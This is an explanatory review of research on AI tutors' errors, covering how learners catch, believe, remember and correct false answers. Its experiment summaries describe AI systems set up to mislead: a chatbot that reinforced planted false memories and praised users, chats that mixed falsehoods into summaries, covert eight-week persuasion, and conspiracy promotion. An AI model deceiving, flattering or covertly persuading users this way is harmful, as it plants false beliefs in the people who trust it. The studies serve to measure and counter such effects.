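One small study had a very different result. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics problems, each with a short solution by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Two of the solutions were wrong, and the students rejected these 92% of the time. The model made the same mistakes in most of its attempts at these problems, so asking it again would probably not have exposed them.

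All of these students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, so they were not novices in the sense used here. Their only task was to judge the solutions, and they had good reason to be suspicious. That suspicion also led them to reject 21% of the correct solutions.

Being that suspicious is reasonable when half of the solutions are wrong. But suppose the same students judged 10,000 solutions just as strictly, and only 1% were wrong. They would catch 92 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject about 2,080 of the 9,900 right ones, so about 23 of every 24 rejections would be mistaken. Few people would keep judging that strictly. They would start accepting solutions they had doubts about, including more of the wrong ones.

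Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Both could be true, because some experience may teach people that chatbots make mistakes, while heavy use may make them less careful. It is also possible that weaker students use AI more, and Deutsch and Oca's correlation, from 38 students and four problems, can't show which explanation is right.

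### When the feedback is always wrong

If suspicion protects learners, a tutor that makes many obvious mistakes might do less damage with each one than a tutor that makes few. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant randomised trial in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems with AI-written feedback that contained errors never, half the time or every time, depending on their group. A fourth group received no feedback. They measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

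Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained more than learners who received no feedback. The researchers report no such gain for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who received none.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the feedback was wrong and thought harder about the problems as a result. The learners' ratings fit this explanation. They rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the bad feedback. Learners who have caught a tutor in three mistakes will probably work out the next problem themselves, but they have no such warning if the tutor has been right a hundred times.

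The middle group's result is the weakest evidence here. Finding a significant gain in two groups but not in a third does not show that the third did worse than the others. Even if it did, a tutor that is wrong half the time is very different from one that is wrong once in a hundred answers. Maths problems may also make errors easier to catch, because learners can often recalculate a result. A beginner who gets constantly wrong feedback on the meaning of statistical terms might have no calculation to check it against.

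The trial's results also don't justify using inaccurate tutors. Each mistake may do less harm when a tutor makes many, but the total harm can still be greater. Learners who received accurate feedback improved too, and only the group with constant errors showed significantly more confusion than learners without feedback.

AI errors may have had little to do with the result of an older trial that people often cite in arguments about harm from AI tutors. In autumn 2023, University of Pennsylvania researchers studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students and gave some of them ChatGPT for maths practice. According to the Hechinger Report, these students solved 48% more practice problems than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a test. The chatbot got only half the problems right, so its errors may have contributed. But many students had just asked for the answer, and the researchers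 mainly attributed the lower scores to students using ChatGPT as a crutch instead of practising the skill themselves.

A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their test scores matched those of students who had practised alone. This doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the researchers had also supplied that version with the correct solutions. It made fewer errors and gave students less to copy, and either change could have removed the harm.

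### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Airport security staff look for weapons in thousands of bags that contain none. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied a laboratory version of this task, in which volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the *low-prevalence effect*.

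People who seldom find what they are looking for stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say they have found it. The volunteers could still recognise a tool as well as before, but they had become readier to assume that there wasn't one. After a long run of correct solutions, Deutsch and Oca's students would probably also have needed stronger evidence before they said a solution was wrong.

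The volunteers searching pictures knew what a tool looked like, but a beginner may read a wrong definition without noticing the error. Rarity should therefore reduce detection most among people who could have caught the error, such as a lecturer checking AI-written notes, and only slightly among people who would have missed it anyway.

Research on pilots and other operators of automated systems has found a related lapse, *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a usually reliable machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. It arose mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention.

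Parasuraman had shown this with Molloy and Singh in 1993. Volunteers performed several flight tasks on a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for them. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. But when the gauges were their only task, they caught failures very efficiently. A student who consults a chatbot halfway through an exercise also has other work to do and a helper that seems dependable. Deutsch and Oca's students had only the solutions to judge, so they were closer to the volunteers who had only the gauges to watch.

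None of these experiments measured how chatbot users' vigilance changes as the error rate falls from, say, 5% to 0.5%. The effect of any drop in vigilance is limited, though, because there are also fewer errors to miss. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, volunteers would miss 35 tools at the higher prevalence, where the miss rate was 7%, and three at the lower prevalence, where it was 30%.

Complacency can add fewer missed errors for beginners than for experts, because beginners already miss most of them. If beginners catch 15% of errors, they miss 85 in every 100, and complacency can raise that to at most 100. Any improvement that removes more than 15% of a system's errors will therefore leave fewer unnoticed, however careless beginners become. An expert who catches 92% of errors misses only 8 in 100. If a better system led that expert to stop checking, it would have to make more than 92% fewer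 errors before fewer went unnoticed.

### When a check is worth the time

People can also stop checking for a perfectly good reason, which is that checking takes time. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *V* the loss that the user avoids by catching the error, and *c* the cost of the check. If the check always exposes an error, it pays only when

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the sociology student needs one minute to look up a definition in the textbook, and a wrong definition would later cause an hour of confusion over Spearman's coefficient. Checking saves time on average if *p*, the chance that the definition is wrong, is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

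| Chance that the answer is wrong | Average time saved by a check | Worth a one-minute check? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 1 minute 12 seconds | Yes, just |
| 1% | 36 seconds | No |
| 0.14% | 5 seconds | No |

The last row uses the error rate from a trial in UK classrooms. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, and an audit of its 3,617 draft messages found five with factual errors. One of the five contained a stray Chinese word, which any pupil would have noticed. The tutors who did the audit may have missed some errors because they were so rare. But if the rate is right, a one-minute check of each message would be worthwhile only if an undetected error wasted more than 12 hours of the pupil's time.

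Under this rule, a student can end up with more false beliefs when a tutor becomes more accurate. Suppose the tutor's error rate falls from 2% to 1%. At 2%, the student spends 100 minutes checking all 100 answers and catches both errors. At 1%, the student sensibly stops checking, misses the one error and loses an hour to it. The student is 40 minutes better off but now holds a false belief that checking would have prevented. This doesn't conflict with the limit for beginners who catch only 15% of errors, because this student caught every error when checking.

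A check may miss the error, which makes it less useful. If the student would recognise the error in only half of the cases after reading the textbook, the break-even error rate doubles to 3.3%. The break-even rate falls when an error would do more harm. A teacher who copies a definition onto a worksheet for 30 pupils risks an hour of confusion for each of them, so a one-minute check saves time on average at any error rate above about 0.06%. The teacher may still skip it, because the pupils would bear most of the loss.

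The effort of checking can't fully explain why so few people detected errors. Li and colleagues paid learners to report errors, and the students at King's had marks to gain, but most in both groups still missed them. The rule also assumes that people know *p*. Some of Li's learners checked an answer only when it seemed to conflict with what they knew. They were in effect treating every other answer as almost certainly right, but for a beginner the absence of a conflict is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

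Beginners often can't tell which answers are doubtful, so they can't save most of the effort of checking by checking only those. A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are doubtful, although Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty.

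## How a wrong answer is believed, remembered and built upon

When a student doesn't notice an error, the harm depends on whether they believe it, remember it and build on it. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, mostly with trivia, short texts and multiple-choice tests. Experiments with AI are recent, and most last no more than a single session.

### Repetition makes a claim feel true

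In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions held two weeks apart. Most of the statements were new each time, but 20 appeared in all three sessions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of those 20 rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements stayed about the same. Ratings rose for the repeated false statements as well as the repeated true ones.

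People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut is often sensible, since people hear most true things more often than any particular falsehood, but it fails when the statement they came across before was false.

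Knowing the right answer protects people less than one might expect. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, showed people false claims, such as that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari. People who knew the right word still rated such a claim as more likely to be true if they had read it earlier in the experiment. The team compared two mathematical models of these judgements. In the one that fitted the answers better, people first go by how easy the claim is to process, and search their knowledge only if that doesn't settle the matter. In the other, they search their knowledge first and go by ease only if they find nothing.

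The effect is modest, though, and it fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people at delays from a few minutes to a month. Across all the delays, repeated statements scored 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The gap was still measurable after a month, but much smaller than at the start. These ratings also may not show belief. Someone whose rating moves from 4.1 to 4.5, with nothing at stake, may have no settled view of the statement and might never act on it.

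Repetition therefore seems unlikely to turn a single chatbot answer into a firm belief, but it probably does more to sustain a belief that already exists. A chatbot often restates a definition in its example and closing summary. The sociology student who copied down the wrong definition of an ordinal variable will reread it before each class, and it will look more familiar every time. If classmates who asked the same question got the same wrong answer, they will repeat it too.

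### The claim outlasts the memory of its source

People can discount a claim from a source they distrust, but only while they connect the claim with that source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students at Yale articles on questions such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, a net 23% of students who trusted the source of an article had moved towards its view, compared with about 7% of those who didn't. Four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared.

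The students had not entirely forgotten the source. In a similar experiment in 1953, Kelman and Hovland reminded some people who the speaker had been, then tested them again, and the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers came back. So people may still be able to say where a claim came from if asked, yet not think of the source when they use the claim.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing one part of this, the rise over time in the influence of a distrusted source. That rise appears mainly when people learn the source after reading the message. The weaker finding is enough to explain why chatbot errors last, because the student trusted the tutor to begin with and only has to stop thinking of the definition as something a chatbot wrote.

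Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) put false statements into short stories, and readers later gave some of them as answers to general-knowledge questions. Readers often thought they had known this false information before reading the stories.

Suppose the university announces in week six that its tutor has been mixing up variable types. A student who remembers getting the definition from the tutor will go back and check it, but one who thinks they always knew it, or heard it in the lecture, has no reason to. Unlike a conversation with a friend, the chat leaves a log that would show where the definition came from, but the student has to think of looking. Even people who learn that a claim is false may go on reasoning from it, which is called the *continued influence effect*.

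### Wrong options come back as answers

A multiple-choice test shows students several false answers, called *lures*, for each true one. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing*, gave students such a test and later asked them to supply answers themselves, warning them not to guess. Overall, taking the first test helped students answer more questions correctly. But the more lures they had read, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they gave a lure as their answer.

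Given the warning, students who were only filling gaps with whatever came to mind should have left those answers blank, so at least some students seem to have thought the lure was right.

In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) tested people immediately and again after a week. Both the benefit and the harm had shrunk by then, but neither had disappeared.

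The order of studying and testing also seems to matter. In *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, a set of three experiments with true/false tests, people were more likely to recall false information later if they had seen it in a test. This happened more when they took the test after studying the material than before, even though people who had already studied chose fewer wrong answers on the test itself. A few still recalled the false version after the researchers had told them it was false and given them the correct one. Butler and Roediger (2008), in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, likewise found that feedback makes people less likely to recall a test's wrong answers later.

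A chatbot's wrong answer could have a stronger or weaker effect than a lure on a test. The chatbot presents its answer as correct and usually gives reasons, while a lure is one of several options, none of them endorsed, so more people would probably believe the chatbot. But a test makes people weigh the options and choose one, which helps them remember the material better than skimming a reply does. The two cases are most alike when a student asks a chatbot for multiple-choice practice questions, which include lures by design. If the chatbot then marks a lure as correct, the student also gets false feedback.

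### Later learning is built on the false piece

People use what they already believe to understand new material, and this works in much the same way whether the belief is true or false. Alvermann, Smith and Readence (1985) gave American sixth-graders texts that contradicted some common ideas. Before reading, some of the pupils wrote down what they already knew about the topic. Those pupils were more likely than the others to let their existing ideas override the text.

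This is a reason to doubt that reading a good textbook will correct a false belief left by a wrong answer. When the sociology student reads that Spearman's coefficient suits ordinal data because it works on ranks, the sentence contradicts the definition in their notes. The student may notice the contradiction, or may decide that the method adds the ranking to the data, a second false belief that makes the first seem consistent with the textbook.

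Using a belief also helps to preserve it. The multiple-choice experiments show that retrieving an answer makes it easier to retrieve later, and there is no reason to think this holds only for correct answers. Each time the student applies the wrong definition in an exercise, they practise recalling it.

However, the more a student builds on a false definition, the more often it will cause problems, such as a method that makes no sense or an exercise whose answer won't come out. Repeated use therefore gives the student more practice with the false definition but also more chances to correct it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the course tests its students.

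### Experiments with misleading AI

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of chatbots and false memories. In it, 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test, while the others first answered 25 questions about the film, five of them misleading. One was about a camera near where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

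One group answered these questions on a form, and another answered them in a chat that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot running on a language model. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted the detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed it, added details and praised their attention. The table gives the average share of the five planted details that people falsely remembered.

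| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of the five details that people in that group falsely remembered (1.82 of five), though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. People in the group were also about twice as confident in these false memories as the control group, and remained more confident than controls a week later.

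The chatbot's effect on false memories shrank by about a third over the week, as the difference between the two groups fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. People usually quote the finding that false memories in the chatbot group did not fade, but those in the control group almost doubled, perhaps because the first test had itself mentioned details that were not in the film. With about 50 people in each group, the estimate is rough, and one week is too short to tell whether the gap keeps closing.

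A chatbot that flatters witnesses is also quite different from a tutor that makes an occasional mistake. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to ordinary use. Its 180 participants read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-written summary of the article, some discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the AI was either honest or mixed false points in with true ones.

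People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points as coming from the article, and correctly remembered the fewest. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest effect. The test followed immediately, so the experiment can't show how long any false memories lasted.

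This time, the people who were misled were less sure of their memories than the other groups that had used an AI. This may be because the chatbot contradicted an article they had just read, while the one in the robbery experiment endorsed what participants had already told it.

In both experiments, people had seen the truth for themselves and were trying to remember it. Someone asking what an ordinal variable is has no earlier memory of the right answer, so a wrong one ought to be easier to adopt. Falsely remembering that a point was in an article also differs from believing the point. For both reasons, neither experiment gives a usable figure for the adoption rate. The statistics course that Li and colleagues studied doesn't give one either, because its practice scores can't separate the people who noticed an error from those who missed it and didn't believe it.

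### When the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants classified pictures of "tissue samples" with dark and light cells as showing an invented disease or not. They first practised a simple rule, for instance that a sample with more dark cells than light ones is positive. Some participants then saw each sample labelled with what was supposedly an AI's recommendation. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples, but wrong for all ten with a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

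In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. Once the labels were gone, people who had seen them still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly without the labels, from 37% to 33%.

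The mistake also spread to a kind of sample the AI had never labelled, with equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that people build on an AI's error and don't merely repeat it, though the task was far simpler than learning statistics.

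These people knew the rule and could see the cells, so they were not novices in the sense used here. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI reported having detected mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Knowing that the AI made mistakes evidently did not stop people from adopting them. Practising alone first did not stop them either. In the third experiment, people who started without the AI misclassified 7% of the critical samples on their own and 37% once they began using it.

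Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", but the unaided part of the experiment came immediately after the aided part. They acknowledge that the participants may just have needed time to start paying attention again, in which case the participants had learned nothing false. The third experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because errors didn't fall much over 40 unaided samples, but only a test on another day could rule it out.

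The AI was also wrong about the same kind of sample every time, which gave people a pattern to learn. A tutor that makes unrelated mistakes in one answer out of a hundred offers no such pattern, so these results apply mainly to errors that a system repeats. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also found, across a range of tasks, that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warning people beforehand reduced the inherited bias, but those who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

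### Three kinds of false belief

People who worry about lasting harm from chatbots often cite research on misconceptions about science, some of which survive years of teaching. Whether that research applies depends on the kind of false belief a chatbot creates.

An *isolated fact* is a wrong date or name that little else depends on. An *everyday misconception* is one that ordinary experience supports, such as the idea that a moving object needs a constant push to keep going, as a shopping trolley seems to. A *planted belief* comes from a source, and the believer would not have arrived at it alone. The student's definition of an ordinal variable is planted, even if it later develops into a misconception.

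Psychologists disagree about why everyday misconceptions are so hard to correct. Michelene Chi argues that people put a concept in the wrong basic category. For example, they think of heat or electric current as a substance that flows from place to place, when it is a process, and fit each new fact into the wrong category. Chi distinguishes this error from simple false beliefs, which people can often drop when contradicted, and from flawed mental models, in which several connected ideas are wrong.

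Stella Vosniadou thinks children form a rough but coherent theory of the physical world and use it to interpret what adults tell them. For a study published in 1992, she and William Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Some had learned that the Earth is round but still assumed that people must stand on flat ground. They combined the two ideas by describing a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside it, or two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot. Other psychologists have since argued that the interview questions helped produce some of these answers.

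Andrea diSessa argues that people have many small intuitions, such as that more effort brings more result, rather than a theory, and that different situations call up different intuitions. A student may therefore reason correctly about one problem and wrongly about another that a physicist would consider identical. On this view, teaching has to change which situations call up each intuition, because most of them are useful somewhere.

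Whichever account is right, training does not seem to erase the old ideas. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements as true or false as fast as they could. Some statements were true on both the childhood view and the scientific one, such as "the Moon goes round the Earth". On others the two views disagreed, such as "the Earth goes round the Sun". People were slower and less accurate when the views disagreed, in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) found a similar trace in biology professors, who, like young children, had more difficulty classifying plants as living than classifying animals as living.

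These are small delays and occasional slips under time pressure, and the professors know that plants are alive. The experiments show that a false idea can still affect a person's responses long after they have stopped believing it, which is a much weaker effect than the belief itself persisting.

Haller and Krauss (2002) gave psychology students and staff at German universities six false statements about what a significant test result means. All of the students and 80% of those who taught statistical methods accepted at least one. Many of the statements present the *p*-value, the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there is no real effect, as the chance that there is no real effect. Most people want to know the latter, so the mistake comes naturally, and a student may then hear it again from a lecturer.

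### Does a planted belief last as long?

There are good reasons to think most planted beliefs don't last as long as everyday misconceptions. People keep seeing moving things that seem to need a push, but daily life gives them no evidence about ordinal variables. The resemblance between "ordinal" and "order" also makes this particular error harder to sustain. On all three theories, a misconception lasts because it depends on something the learner already has, whether a category, a theory or an intuition. A wrong definition from a chatbot usually has no such support.

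The research also has a selection problem. Psychologists and teachers study the misconceptions that students still hold after a course, because those cause trouble. Nobody collects the false ideas that students lose within a few days. An average lifetime taken from this research would therefore greatly overestimate how long false beliefs last in general.

But some chatbot errors will match an intuition the person already has. If the tutor says that a *p*-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that there is no effect, it lends authority to what the student was already inclined to think. The resulting belief comes from the tutor but is also supported by intuition, and it could plausibly last for a career. Chatbots learn from human writing, in which such mistakes are common, so these mistakes may be over-represented among chatbot errors. Better models have probably learned to avoid the famous examples,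 and finding out how many of their remaining errors are of this kind would require a count of actual errors.

A planted belief can also gain support later, from the notes, exercises and further beliefs the student builds around it. If the student continues in the subject, that support might help sustain the belief, as everyday experience helps sustain misconceptions about the physical world. No experiment seems to have tested this with an error from a chatbot.

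### Ordinary forgetting

The main protection against a wrong answer may be that people forget most of what they read. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables. When he relearned a list a day later, he saved only about a third of the original effort, and after a month about a fifth. People remember meaningful material for longer, particularly if they study it over a period. In a 2010 review, Custers concluded that students retain roughly two thirds to three quarters of what they learned in science courses after one year, and slightly less than half after two.

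A false answer that someone reads once, out of curiosity, should be forgotten quickly, like the syllables, though not quite as fast. One that a student copies down, revises and uses in exercises should be remembered more like the rest of the course. False beliefs would then last anywhere from a few days to several years if nobody corrected them. This range is an inference from how people forget true things, and assumes that they forget false ones at a similar rate.

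Someone who has forgotten a claim may still find it faintly familiar, and the illusory truth experiments suggest that they will then accept it a little more readily the next time they encounter it. They are more likely to encounter it again if the error is shared.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Small doses of misleading text may not reliably build up into beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a large field experiment from November 2026, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group got a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second got an ordinary chatbot. The third got an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation that was openly meant to persuade them.

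Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This tempers the more alarming readings of the laboratory work, because it suggests that people absorb little from remarks a chatbot drops into conversations about something else. But Velez and colleagues measured opinions, not factual beliefs, and their participants already had a view for the chatbot to argue against. A beginner who asks for the definition of an ordinal variable has no view to defend, wants an answer and is paying attention to it. In those respects the situation is more like the open conversation, although the tutor isn't trying to persuade anybody. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false claims people come across in passing than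 about wrong answers to questions they have asked.

Other studies of opinions have followed the effects of AI conversations for several weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about housing, immigration and the economy made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. For factual beliefs, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory can make people believe it more, although later corrections reversed the effect.

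No published study appears to have followed an ordinary chatbot's errors in people's memories for months. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) came close, with a month-long experiment in which 67 people discussed with an AI whether news items were real or fake and were tested without it at intervals. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, which hints that people who rely on an AI may become worse at catching falsehoods by themselves. But the researchers wanted an AI that gave good advice, so they first tested it on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong, which are the ones a study of lasting errors would need to follow.

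## What it takes to correct a false belief

If the university discovers its tutor's mistake about ordinal variables only in week six, some students will already have used the wrong definition in exercises. To correct this, someone has to discover the error, reach the students who saw it, change what they believe, and make sure the correction lasts.

Psychologists have run many experiments on how to change a false belief, and fewer on how long the change lasts. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the false claim and knew who had read it. A company that runs a chatbot has to find the error and the people who read it before it can correct anything.

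### Finding the error

Users who notice an error can report it, but few do. Even the learners in Li and colleagues' study, who earned a bonus for reporting errors, had only about a 15% chance of reporting one. One report may be enough to correct an error that many people receive. If ten people receive the same wrong answer and each independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 80%. A random error that reaches only one person has a 15% chance of being reported. Ordinary users get no bonus, so they probably report less. If each has only a 1% chance of reporting an error, 69 people must receive it for the chance of at least one report to reach 50%. Companies therefore probably hear about most of the errors their chatbots repeat to thousands of people, but very few of the rest.

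A company could also recheck old answers with a newer model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 old answers are wrong, and the newer model flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. It would flag 900 wrong answers and 1,980 right ones. If the company sent a correction for every flagged answer, it would tell more than twice as many people to drop a true belief as a false one. For most of the corrections to be justified, the newer model would have to flag less than about 0.9% of the right answers.

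### Reaching the people who saw it

No major chatbot company appears to notify users when an answer they received turns out to be wrong. When a company fixes a mistake, it usually changes the model or the sources the model draws on, which helps the next person who asks. The old answer stays in the earlier user's chat history with no sign that it was wrong. Chatbots often admit a mistake when a user questions it, but a user who does that has already noticed a problem.

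Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, mention that Facebook has introduced notices for users who come across misleading information. A chatbot company is in one respect better placed to notify its users, because it often has a log of who asked a question and the exact answer they got. If several users got the same wrong answer, the company could search the log for it and write to everyone who received it.

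The log would not cover everyone, though. Some people use chatbots without an account or delete their chats, and a student's classmates may have copied the definition from the student's notes. Searching old conversations about illness or debt for mistakes would also raise privacy concerns. A company that told users about every error it found might look less reliable than a competitor that did not, even if its chatbot made fewer mistakes. No company seems to have published a trial of such notices, so nobody knows how many people would read one.

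### Errors that return through other sources

Wrong answers also get into web pages, which chatbots then read. For example, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for Burke County, an error that came from a website with a lot of AI-generated content. If a company corrects its chatbot but such a page stays up, the error may return in its own product or in someone else's.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this process with four Chinese language models. Over five rounds, the models wrote short articles from a mix of true and false accounts of twelve facts. In one version, each round's articles became part of the material for the next, while in the other, outside material took their place.

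By the last round, recycling the articles had raised the share that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, but the share that endorsed it had fallen by 8.3 points. The models tended to replace flat assertions of the claim with statements that other people were reporting it. This helps a careful reader, but the next model to use the article still receives the whole false claim.

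Liu then removed the false details from some of the recycled articles. In most cases, the models reproduced the errors about as often as before, because the outside material still contained them. That material had three false accounts for every true one, a far higher share of false accounts than a model would find on most subjects, so the percentages don't apply to the web in general. The result still suggests that correcting copies of an error achieves little while its original source is available.

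### The warehouse fire

People may keep reasoning from a false claim even after they receive a correction. The classic demonstration of this continued influence effect is an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994. In a French replication by Laurent and colleagues, people read 15 short messages about an investigation into a warehouse fire. They learned from the sixth message that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet before the fire, and from the thirteenth that the closet had actually been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty.

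Everyone then answers questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. People who read about the paint and gas tend to mention them in their answers, although they remember the reports as well as the control group does.

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, investigated why people keep using a claim after it has been corrected. In one experiment, some readers learned only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most could recall this later, but they seldom used it to explain the fire. On average, they gave 1.1 answers consistent with paint and gas as the cause, compared with 3.4 among readers who were told that the materials were in the closet and then that they weren't. Having paint and gas in mind was therefore not enough to make people use them as an explanation. People kept using the false claim because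 it explained the smoke and explosions, and the correction gave them no other explanation.

A second experiment, with 81 students, tested this by giving some of them another explanation.

| What the students read | Answers that fitted a paint-and-gas explanation (average) |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas were in the closet | 4.32 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty | 4.14 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty and investigators had found petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 |
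| The closet was empty from the start, and investigators had found petrol-soaked rags | 2.10 |

The retraction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Adding evidence of arson removed most of the false claim's effect. But the students given this evidence still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others who had read about them, so the claim still had some influence.

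A wrong definition is easier to correct in one respect, because the right definition can replace it. If the tutor notifies students only that its answer was wrong, they are left without a definition and may fall back on the old one. A better notice would explain that ordinal categories have an order and that the earlier answer described a nominal variable. Some chatbot errors, though, have no correct version to replace them. If a chatbot has invented a court case, the user can learn only that the case doesn't exist, and an argument that relied on it may have no other support.

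The effect may also be smaller than it appeared in the original experiment, where it was *d* = 1.52, meaning the two groups' averages differed by about one and a half standard deviations. In the French version it was 0.69, and with only 44 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

### How much a correction achieves

In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) combined the results of 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (correlation *r* = 0.35). The effect was much larger for claims that researchers had made up for the experiments (0.48) than for false claims already in circulation (0.14).

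A chatbot's wrong definition starts out more like a made-up claim, because the student has no earlier attachment to it. It becomes more like a claim the student was already attached to if classmates repeat it or the student comes to rely on it.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. On average, very little influence remained (*r* = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation).

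But Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions apply to a student who trusted the tutor, has reread the definition every week and hears about the mistake in week six. They also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, so a notice from the tutor itself might work better than one from somebody else.

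A meta-analysis published in 2023 concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that this average combined how far people had moved away from the false claim (counted as positive) with how far they still believed it (counted as negative). By the same method, a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five would score zero, because the five pounds lost would cancel out the five not lost. When Simmons separated the two measures, he found clear evidence that debunking reduced belief in the false claims (*d* = 0.48) and that some belief persisted (*d* = −0.39).

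Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered a similar objection. They put the correction effect at 0.39 and denied having suggested that corrections don't work. They had combined the measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. The published results also looked skewed, because researchers who study correction seemed to leave out failed corrections and those who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little persisted.

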